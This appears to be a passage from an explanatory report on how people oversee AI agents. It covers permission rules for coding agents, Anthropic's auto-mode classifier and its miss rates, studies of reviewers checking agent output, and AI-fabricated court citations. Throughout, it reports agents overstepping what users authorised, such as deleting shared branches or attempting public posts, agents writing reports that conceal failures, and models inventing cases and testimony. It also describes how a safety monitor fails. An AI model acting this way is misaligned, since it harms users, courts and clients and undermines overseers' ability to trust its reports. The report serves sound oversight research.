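Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a bug that has put wrong totals on invoices. The rule would sort six of the agent's possible actions like this:

| Action | Can someone undo it cheaply? | Possible harm | Who is affected | Decision |
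|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the billing code | Nothing to undo | Very small | Nobody | Let it run |
| Edit a file in the project | Yes, from a saved version | Small | The user | Let it run and review the pull request |
| Push the fix to its own branch of a private project | Yes | Small | The user | Let it run |
| Delete old branches from the shared project | Only if someone has a copy | Lost work | Colleagues | Ask first |
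| Correct invoices in the live database | Only with a recent backup that works | Serious | The company and its customers | Ask first |
| Email corrected invoices to customers | No | Serious if the new totals are wrong | Customers | Ask first |

The answers depend on the setup as well as the action. If the project were public, pushing a file containing a password would leak the password irreversibly. If the database kept every earlier version of each invoice, a correction to the records would be easier to undo, but customers might still see the wrong figures before then.

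Auto mode sorts actions in a similar way, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because reading changes nothing and the project's saved history shows every edit. A classifier judges most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services. It has more than twenty rules for what to block, including destroying data or sending it outside the company, weakening security, using code or services the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or changing shared systems.

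The classifier also checks whether the user asked for the action. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user told the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared project, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, even though that job could have belonged to someone else. If the user had named the exact branches or job, a second approval would have added little. An approval request should therefore name what the agent is about to change as well as the command it will run.

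Some of Anthropic's customers follow similar rules. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers who use auto mode for most of their work. Chad Kunsman at the software company Gusto still checks each action by hand when an agent is working on production infrastructure. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages, and Kai Zhou at the self-driving company Nuro checks the agent's comments on colleagues' pull requests before they are posted. Anthropic picked these customers for its own website, so their habits don't show that such rules work.

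The rule should produce few questions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of almost a million sampled actions by agents on its public service for developers were irreversible, or one in 125. At ten actions per message, an agent that asked about only those would interrupt its user about once every 12 messages. This figure is rough because a model made the estimate from single actions and could not always distinguish real ones from tests, and because the rule also covers some reversible actions and exempts some trivial irreversible ones.

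Besides seeing fewer prompts, reviewers need to understand what each action will change. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved most of the dangerous commands.

### Letting a model approve the rest

Many actions fall between the plainly safe ones and the few that a person should see, and these could occasionally do harm. Auto mode gives them to the classifier. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review, which passes some approvals to a separate reviewer agent, according to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*. In October 2026, Anthropic said it would also make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps for individuals and teams.

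The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's reasons for those actions so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. A quick first check leans toward blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first one flags. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it has to ask the user. Inside Anthropic, the classifier stopped an agent from posting a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed.

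Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorized. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The quick check alone missed only 6.6% of the dangerous cases but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions, which would have brought back many of the interruptions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as authorized by the user.

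The 11% miss rate in the tester study does not prove that the newer version is better, because that study used different commands. But Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier on synthetic attacks before and after Anthropic strengthened it, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, to see whether auto mode also prevents harm in real work. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of harm that Anthropic tested.

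Auto mode was still optional and users chose when to use it, so this was not a randomized comparison. If others, like Kunsman, switch to manual approval for production systems, manual sessions will include more of the work in which an agent can do serious damage. The sample also included only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. If the safety systems flagged more harmless auto mode sessions than harmless manual ones, auto mode would look safer than it is. The result agrees with the tester study, but doesn't show that switching modes would cut serious harm by more than half.

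Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though it found that testers approved 86% of dangerous commands. In its account of the earlier version of auto mode, Anthropic said that the feature was arguably a step backward for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and that it was mainly for people who would otherwise skip the checks. The advice makes sense if people read a rare request about their own production system much more carefully than the testers read theirs, which the tester study did not measure. A cautious company could keep the classifier running and also require a person's approval for high-stakes production changes.

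Auto mode saves users a good deal of attention because, according to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Some of the saved effort moves to the people who review finished work. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25% more pull requests, which gives reviewers more to read.

### How supervision changes with experience

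People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. In the February study, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops.

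Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Users sometimes interrupt without having caught an error. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

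Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It says they should instead ask whether people can monitor an agent and step in when needed. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its later study of testers offers some support for it. Anthropic also notes that users may be slower to make the same change in fields such as law, where work is harder to check than code.

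Monitoring also works only when the user has time to intervene. A user can redirect an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but few people could have noticed and stopped the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds. Actions that do damage that quickly need a check before they run, or a delay such as Railway's 48 hours.

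## Presenting the work so that a reviewer can find errors

Stopping an agent at the right moment helps only if the reviewer can tell whether its work is wrong. That depends partly on what the agent gives the reviewer, which also affects whether checking the work takes less effort than doing it.

Better drafts do not always save reviewers time. In a pilot study, *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-written reports on 24 cases. They rated the drafts about as highly as their own writing but did not report saving significant time, because they were responsible for every statement and had to verify each one. In *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026), people who compile datasets from published papers had a better experience. They preferred checking fields the AI had filled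 in to filling them in themselves, and could compare each field with a supporting paragraph. One user guessed that a literature review would go twice as fast.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments, with 731 people, that tested whether people accept fewer wrong answers when checking is easier. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the route drawn on the maze. Wrong routes went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the mistake.

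In small and medium mazes, the drawn route did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which were slow to solve by hand, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. A list of directions ("left, up, right") described the same route but was tedious to follow, and it helped no more than the bare suggestion. When the researchers colored the part of the route beyond the wall blue, the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong suggestions.

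Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned $0.50 for a correct maze than when they earned $0.01. This fits Lijo's model of checking time, in which reviewers miss fewer errors when the errors are quicker to find or have worse consequences for them. However, few errors in professional work are as easy to recognize as a line through a maze wall.

### What an agent can hand over with its result

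Most agents give the user a trace, which is a record of their steps. They may also provide a summary, links to sources, a list of assumptions or, for code, test results and a diff showing the changed lines. Each of these helps a reviewer find some errors but not others.

| Handed over with the result | Errors it can expose | Errors it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | A skipped step, a poor source, a guess in place of a missing fact | A small slip among many ordinary steps; anything the agent recorded wrongly |
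| Summary | A misunderstood request or an implausible conclusion | Mistakes in single steps; failures the agent does not mention |
| Links to sources | A claim that its source does not support | Better sources the agent never opened; bad reasoning from accurate facts |
| List of assumptions | A choice the user would have made differently | Assumptions missing from the list |
| Diff | An unwanted or mistaken change | A necessary change that is missing; effects on code elsewhere |
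| Test results | Failures in the cases that the tests cover | Failures in other cases; tests that check for the wrong thing |

The agent itself writes the summaries and assumption lists, and much of the text in a trace. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents wrote reports that concealed failures. It also cites a study of experienced developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and treated passing tests as proof that its code was correct. A reviewer needs at least some evidence that was not written by the agent, such as the source page itself.

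### Three studies of people checking an agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and used the standard trace, which lists the agent's actions with summaries and screenshots. They could also edit the agent's plan or take over the browser. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

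The errors were small but changed the answer. In the aquarium task, the agent tried six times to find the youth price, failed, and then estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, where residents pay a different price. In the one failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items in the cart, although the browser showed two.

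These figures measure how often a participant and the agent, working together, failed, not how often participants noticed errors. A participant could notice an error and fail to fix it, or decide that five recipes out of six were good enough.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers with one of three aids, which the researchers had made by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation version explained the answer in a short text with links to marked screenshots. A specification summary listed the requirements for a correct answer, whether the agent had met them, and what the agent had assumed.

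Participants correctly judged wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart (9 of 23 judgments), 52% with the citations (12 of 23) and 65% with the specification (15 of 23). The specification also took longest, at almost nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the others. These samples are small, and each aid came with its own set of tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the difference.

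For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the specification and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

The paper reports the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely individual results spread around their average.) The formula is

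g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

where M₁ and M₂ are the averages with the new and the old interface, s is the standard deviation, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. When participants found an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. The difference of 41 seconds is about 0.67 standard deviations, and the correction brings g to −0.65. The minus sign means that the new interface was faster. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

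Participants checked answers faster with the new interface, but their accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, or from 35 to 37 correct judgments out of 48 (g = 0.18). The paper's figures imply that this gain did not come from catching more errors, since participants rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. Instead, they stopped rejecting correct answers, which they had done twice with the old interface. They were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one (g = 0.85).

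With so few participants, all of these effects are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time saving runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are consistent with anything from a very large speedup to a slight slowdown. The time estimate of −0.65 also covers only the cases in which participants found the error. Over all answers, the new interface saved about 12 seconds (g = −0.29). The interval for accuracy, −0.52 to 0.94, allows for a useful improvement or some harm. The interval for participants' confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero.

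With only twelve participants, the study can show that reviewers make a certain kind of mistake and why, but not how often other reviewers would make it. Participants could use the browser freely, and many checked the answer by doing the task themselves. The researchers suggest this may have made accuracy more similar across the interfaces, and several participants said they would not go to such trouble in everyday work.

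### How a reasonable process makes a wrong answer convincing

In the second study, half of the participants accepted at least one wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Others were convinced by supporting evidence on the screen.

An agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a mistake in one step. A flowchart of the aquarium task might show the agent opening the ticket page, reading the daily prices, reading the price of a pass and subtracting. Every box would look right even if the agent had guessed the youth price. A reviewer who would have taken the same steps may then mistake checking the plan for checking the answer.

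Participants also used the agent's process to find errors, so hiding it is not the solution. One task required the agent to check whether the people recommending a hike had children, and a participant saw from the steps that the agent had not done so. Participants who had the specification went back to the full trace more often than those who had the other aids, and some found the specification confusing without the steps behind it.

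The third study's interface connected the two, but it put a green check mark on each requirement that the agent's trace recorded as met, even if the trace was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these marks may have contributed to the false confidence. A safer design might show the evidence for each requirement and let the reviewer mark it as met, though the study did not test this.

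Diagrams can help reviewers when the error is visible in the diagram itself. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, showed 125 students worked solutions to school math problems, either as plain text or in one of three interactive formats. Students judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly with plain text and 85.6% with an interactive diagram that linked each quantity to the next. They also identified the faulty step more often with the diagram (85.2% of cases) than with plain text (66.1%). All the numbers were on the screen, so students could redo the arithmetic without looking anything up. But a guessed aquarium price looks like any other number, so a reviewer has to check the aquarium's website to catch it. Nine of every ten solutions in the experiment were also wrong, so suspicion helped students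 more than it would in ordinary work.

### Explanations, citations and warnings

Explanations can make reviewers worse at finding errors while making them faster. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages most relevant to the answer, and the last saw an explanation written by a language model. The paper's figures for accuracy and acceptance imply roughly these results:

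| Support for the reviewer | Time per answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 41% | 2% |

Overall accuracy was similar in all three groups, between 81% and 86%, because most of the answers were correct and people with the explanation accepted nearly all of the correct ones. A company that measured only overall accuracy could adopt the explanations because they made review faster, without noticing that reviewers missed more than half of the errors.

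The passages were a good compromise for short facts such as a location. For lists and summaries, which draw on more of the article, people with the full text did best, but their lead over people with passages was not statistically significant. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, which probably made its explanations more persuasive than those from a neutral check. Participants were members of the public, and professionals may read more critically.

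Links to sources seem to help, even though many people ignore them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional AI, half of which were wrong. People agreed with 78% of the wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 83% when they also saw an explanation, 68% when they also saw sources, and 77% when they saw both. Adding an explanation therefore removed most of the benefit of the sources.

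In the same experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When people did click, they answered correctly 37% of the time despite a wrong answer from the AI, compared with 24% when they had sources but did not click. People who click may be more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which reviewers cannot take for granted. (Checking legal citations needs a procedure of its own.)

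Explanations for wrong answers misled people less often when they contradicted themselves. For example, one wrong answer said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones.

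Reading an AI's sources does not fully protect a reviewer from error. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. They had to judge whether each source supported the AI's answer. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. When a physician was wrong and the AI was right, the physician switched to the right answer 77% of the time if at least one source seemed to support it, and 34% if none did.

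The same trust did harm when the AI was wrong and the physician had been right. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians' own judgments of the sources defined the groups, so the experiment does not prove that the citations caused the switches. It does show that a reviewer can open a source, judge it relevant and still end up with a wrong answer. It would help reviewers to ask what else the source would have to cover for the claim to be true, such as particular patients or years.

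Some products try to direct reviewers' attention by marking where the model is unsure. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* with 192 people who answered hard medical questions. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. Showing a level of uncertainty for each reasoning step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. Neither these displays nor a single score for the whole answer reliably improved accuracy. The researchers did not select the AI's answers for the quality of their uncertainty estimates. Models are also often confident when they are wrong, so an unmarked passage may still need checking.

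Reviewers may not check all this material carefully, even when the stakes are high. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), only 38.9% of respondents said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check AI answers. A firm that wants reviewers to open the sources should therefore make them quick to open and give reviewers a reason to care about what they find.

### The same mistake in two presentations

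Suppose a company is deciding whether to sell home batteries in the United States and asks an agent for a market summary. The agent writes that sales grew by 40% in a year, from $500 million in 2024 to $700 million in 2025. Both numbers are real, but the 2024 number covers only the United States, while the 2025 number also includes Canada. US sales in 2025 were $540 million, so the US market grew by only 8%.

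In one version, the agent submits eight pages of fluent text with a list of 14 sources at the end and a trace of 60 steps. To find the flaw, a reviewer has to:

1. decide to check the growth rate, although nothing in the text makes it look doubtful;
2. search the trace for the steps in which the agent found the two sales figures;
3. open both industry reports and find the right tables;
4. read the notes to each table to see which countries it covers;
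5. find the 2025 figure for the United States alone and recalculate the growth rate.

A reviewer who reads only the trace will see a reasonable process. The agent searched for sales figures, opened two respectable reports and divided correctly.

In the other version, the agent puts the calculation directly under the claim. Beside each figure is the row it came from, with its original label and a link to the page: "United States, 2024" and "United States and Canada, 2025". Below them is an assumption: "Both figures cover the same market." Now the reviewer has to:

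1. compare the two labels with the assumption and notice that Canada appears in only one;
2. follow the link to the 2025 report, find the figure for the United States and recalculate.

The agent made the same mistake in both versions, but a reviewer can see it in the second without opening any sources because the agent kept the original labels. If the agent had copied only the two numbers and put a green check mark next to "Same market", the reviewer would have had to open both reports to find the mistake, and would have had less reason to do so.

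## Reviewing legal work

A court brief is a written argument asking a judge to rule for one party. Most of its legal claims rest on earlier decisions, and the other side can also look up almost all the decisions it cites. Briefs should therefore be easier to check than most professional writing. Judges also publish their reasons when they punish a lawyer for a false citation, so court filings provide better evidence of failed review than contracts or private advice do.

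Suppose a customer refuses to pay a supplier's invoices. The supplier sues, and the customer asks the court to dismiss the case. The supplier's lawyer gives an agent built for legal work the complaint, the contract and the customer's motion, and asks for a brief opposing it. The agent searches for court decisions that help the supplier and returns 12 pages with 30 citations. The lawyer first reads the draft for its argument and cuts whatever the client doesn't need, to avoid verifying citations that the court will never see.

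### From draft to filing

The lawyer then confirms that each cited decision exists. Software can do most of this, because an American citation usually gives the volume and page of a series of court reports. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service from the nonprofit Free Law Project that compares a brief's citations with the more than 18 million citations in its collection and flags those it can't find. A flagged citation may be real but missing from the collection, so someone has to look elsewhere before calling it fabricated. The service may also miss a fake citation if the agent put an invented case name on a real volume and page number, so someone should compare the name, court and year as well.

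Searching for a case by name is a less reliable way to check that it exists than it used to be, because real judgments now discuss fake cases. Charlotin, a researcher who keeps a database of court decisions about AI fabrications, lists a Tennessee ruling with an editor's note that some of the citations in the ruling do not exist. A hurried lawyer who searches for one of those case names could find the ruling and take it as confirmation that the case is real.

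The next step is to check the quotations. A program can search a decision for the quoted words, and if they are missing, the lawyer has to find out why. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware Court of Chancery case, the plaintiffs filed a brief in January 2026, and five days later the defendants pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the plaintiffs' lawyer then filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. An invented quotation may mean the agent described a decision without reading it, so the lawyer also needs to check the sentences around the quotation. Even an exact quotation can mislead if it comes from a dissent or from the judge's summary of an argument the court rejected.

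The lawyer also has to decide whether each case supports the point the brief cites it for, which usually means reading it. For example, the supplier's brief might cite a decision for the rule that a customer who keeps goods for 60 days has accepted them. The decision exists and the quotation is exact, but the contract in that case set a 60-day limit and the supplier's contract doesn't. Software that checks citations would pass this citation. Some products shorten the search by linking to the relevant passage, as Thomson Reuters says CoCounsel's footnotes do, but the lawyer still has to read enough of the decision to notice the 60-day clause.

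A decision can support the point it is cited for and no longer be good law, because a higher court has overturned it or a legislature has changed the rule. Lawyers check this with a citator, a database that records how later courts have treated each decision. The established citators require paid subscriptions, and Hicks says that Free Law Project is still building and testing a free one. Software is good at finding the later decisions, but a lawyer has to judge whether they matter, since an appeals court may have reversed the decision's ruling on damages but not its reasoning about the contract.

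The last check is for relevant authority that the brief leaves out. This is the hardest check because nothing in the draft points to what is missing. The lawyer can start with the decisions in the customer's motion, see which ones the agent did not address, and run a separate search. Search software helps, but it cannot show that the search is complete. The American Bar Association's model rules require lawyers to tell the court about controlling decisions that go directly against their client if the other side has not mentioned them.

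Citation checks miss other kinds of errors. Hicks cites tests by Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice. Agents can also invent facts. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that in September 2026 the state's highest court fined a lawyer over an appeal that included police testimony made up by ChatGPT. The lawyer in the invoice case should therefore compare every factual statement with the contract and the court record. If the agent later shortens or rewrites anything, the lawyer should check the affected passages again before signing.

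### Why checking a sample is not enough

If each of the 30 citations independently has a 2% chance of being fabricated, the chance that all 30 are real is 0.98^30, or about 55%. About 45% of such briefs would therefore contain at least one fabricated citation. To keep that share below 1%, the agent could fabricate no more than about one citation in 3,000.

A lawyer short of time might check 10 of the 30 citations, chosen at random. If exactly one is fabricated, there is a two-in-three chance that the lawyer won't check it. Some lawyers would remove only the fabrications they found, and others would check the whole brief after finding one. The table gives the results for both approaches.

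| Citations checked | Chance of missing a single fabrication | Briefs filed with a fabrication if the lawyer removes only those found | Briefs filed with a fabrication if one find leads to a full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 67% | 33% | 27% |
| 20 | 33% | 18% | 12% |
| All 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row holds only if the lawyer recognizes every fabricated citation when looking it up. A firm can check a sample to estimate how often an agent fabricates citations across hundreds of briefs, but sampling is a poor way to clear one brief for filing.

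Fabrications probably cluster rather than occur independently, since an agent that can't find support for an argument may invent several cases for it. In the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, three briefs contained 15 fake citations and eight fabricated quotations, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). If fabrications cluster like this, fewer than 45% of briefs will contain one, and checking a sample of citations will be more likely to expose the briefs that do. A lawyer who checks 10 citations at random in a brief with five fabrications will miss all five only about 11% of the time.

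Checking that cited cases exist takes so little time that there's little reason to check only a sample. At one minute each, a lawyer can check all 30 citations in a brief by hand in half an hour, and software can do most of the work at once. Reading the 30 cases at 15 minutes each takes seven and a half hours, possibly longer than a lawyer would have needed to write the brief with cases they already knew. If 5% of the citations are to real cases that don't support the point, about 79% of such briefs contain at least one, and the lawyer spends an average of five hours reading for each one found. Reading every case is worthwhile if missing a misdescribed case would do the client or the firm more harm than losing those five hours plus the time needed to fix the citation.

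A sensible compromise is to check that every cited case exists and is quoted accurately, and to spend most of the reading time on the cases the argument depends on. The sixth case in a string of citations for an undisputed rule needs less reading than the only case on a disputed point. But the reviewer still needs to confirm that it exists, because a judge who can't find it will doubt the rest of the brief.

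### How often legal AI tools are wrong

The 2% and 5% in these examples are invented, and published tests do not provide good replacements. The best-known test is now out of date. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial research tools and GPT-4 on more than 200 legal questions and reviewed the answers by hand. They registered the design in advance, so they could not adjust it to suit the results. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

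Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on about 33%. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. GPT-4, which had no legal database, hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

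The commercial tools searched for real legal documents before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Magesh and colleagues explain why this method doesn't eliminate hallucinations, although some vendors had claimed it did. A search may return text that resembles the question but comes from the wrong state or period, and the model may then apply a general rule it learned in training instead of a special rule in the document. In one answer, Lexis+ AI applied the abortion standard from *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Casey* is a real case, so checking that it exists would not have caught the error.

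These figures describe products from 2024. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (June 2026) still gives the 17% to 33% range in the present tense. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) more sensibly advises caution, because the study appears to have tested older versions. The rates also apply to whole answers, so a firm can't use them as the chance that a single citation is fabricated.

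Newer legal research tools still produce fake citations, though court cases don't show how often. In January 2026, a federal judge in Pennsylvania fined a lawyer $4,000 over eight fake citations from a leading legal research tool, according to Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI’s Fake Cites* (2026). In *United States v. Farris*, where a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, the appeals court wrote in April that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", as quoted by Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

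The 2026 benchmarks test newer models on harder work. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark has more than 1,200 tasks from 24 practice areas, and lawyers wrote over 75,000 criteria for grading them. In May, leading models fully completed fewer than 10% of the tasks (Baruo, 2026, *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB*).

That result may be less bad than it sounds, because a model failed a task if it missed even one criterion, and tasks have about 62 criteria on average. A model that met each one 96% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about 8% of the tasks. A memo with one missing date and a memo with the wrong conclusion both count as failures. Still, by these standards, a lawyer reviewing the models' work would have had something to correct more than nine times in ten. Stronger models have come out since.

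The best models do much better on short questions. Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), which ranks models on a wide range of legal reasoning tasks, put Claude Fable 5 first in October with 88.56%, barely ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. Even the top score means about one wrong answer in nine. A brief depends on many such judgments, and on research that the questions don't require.

In a 2025 Vals AI report, Harvey's AI assistant scored 72.1% on summarizing documents and lawyers scored 50.3%, according to New Market Pitch's *Is Harvey better than a lawyer today?*. This result is a fair reason to let an agent write the first summary, but it doesn't measure how well the same lawyers would have found the errors in Harvey's summaries. A lawyer who scores 50.3% at writing summaries may not be a very good judge of them either.

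The closest thing to a test of the whole arrangement is *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025), a randomized trial in which upper-level law students did six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity on most tasks, with gains ranging from about a third to well over 100%. Students who used Vincent AI handed in about as many hallucinations as those without AI, and those who used o1-preview handed in more. Since the students could correct the work before submitting it, these were escaped errors. Unlike o1-preview, Vincent AI looked up legal sources, which suggests that what the tool gives its user affects how many errors get through. But the participants were students, no client or judge was waiting for the result, and both tools are now old.

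None of these tests planted known errors in an agent's brief and counted how many a practicing lawyer found, so a firm that wants to know its lawyers' detection rate has to measure it.

### What sanctions reveal about failed review

Court sanctions show where review breaks down, but not how often. The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. One lawyer researched a brief with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions, and another signed it without reading the cases it cited. The lawyers stood by the cases even after the other side could not find them. Hicks quotes the judge, P. Kevin Castel, who wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty and, Vaquill notes, based a finding of bad faith on conscious avoidance and misleading statements to the court.

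In *Mata*, the person who signed the filing relied on the person who drafted it. Three years later, the same thing happened on both sides of *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a fee dispute in Mississippi between a lawyer and a city. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who used AI without verifying the results and a local lawyer who signed the briefs without reviewing them. ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* reports that the court discovered the problem when it could not locate some of the cited authorities.

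On June 8, 2026, Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case. The two out-of-state lawyers had to pay $3,500 and $2,500, and the local lawyers $1,000 each. The judge also barred the out-of-state lawyers from the district for two years, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. 404 Media's *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI, Cancels Trial* reports that she canceled the trial as well, which delayed the clients' case. Two lawyers had nominally approved each side's briefs, but neither local lawyer knew that AI was involved, and their sign-off did not help catch the errors.

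In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. Sparing the lawyer may have been fair, but someone who starts reviewing a brief just before the deadline can't read 30 cases. A firm could avoid this by setting a time after which local counsel will not sign.

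Having more lawyers sign a document does not catch errors if each assumes that another has checked it. In February, a federal judge in Kansas fined four lawyers in a patent case a total of $12,000 for signing documents with fake citations, quotations and statements of authority, according to Mealey's *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (2026).

Judges are the last readers who can stop fabricated cases from affecting a decision, and they sometimes miss them too. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case, the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial court's order because it relied on cases that do not exist. The husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted the order, as lawyers in American trial courts often do, and the judge had signed it. The wife pointed out the fake cases on appeal. The husband's lawyer responded with a brief containing more of them, and the appeals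 court imposed a $2,500 penalty.

Some fabrications come from courts themselves. Charlotin's database includes a 2025 decision in which Colombia's Supreme Court quashed a judge's order over two false quotations. News From The States reports that Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, admitted that court staff had used AI to draft a flawed order. A lawyer's mistake is much more serious once a judge adopts it, because the order binds people until another court reverses it, and other lawyers may cite the order.

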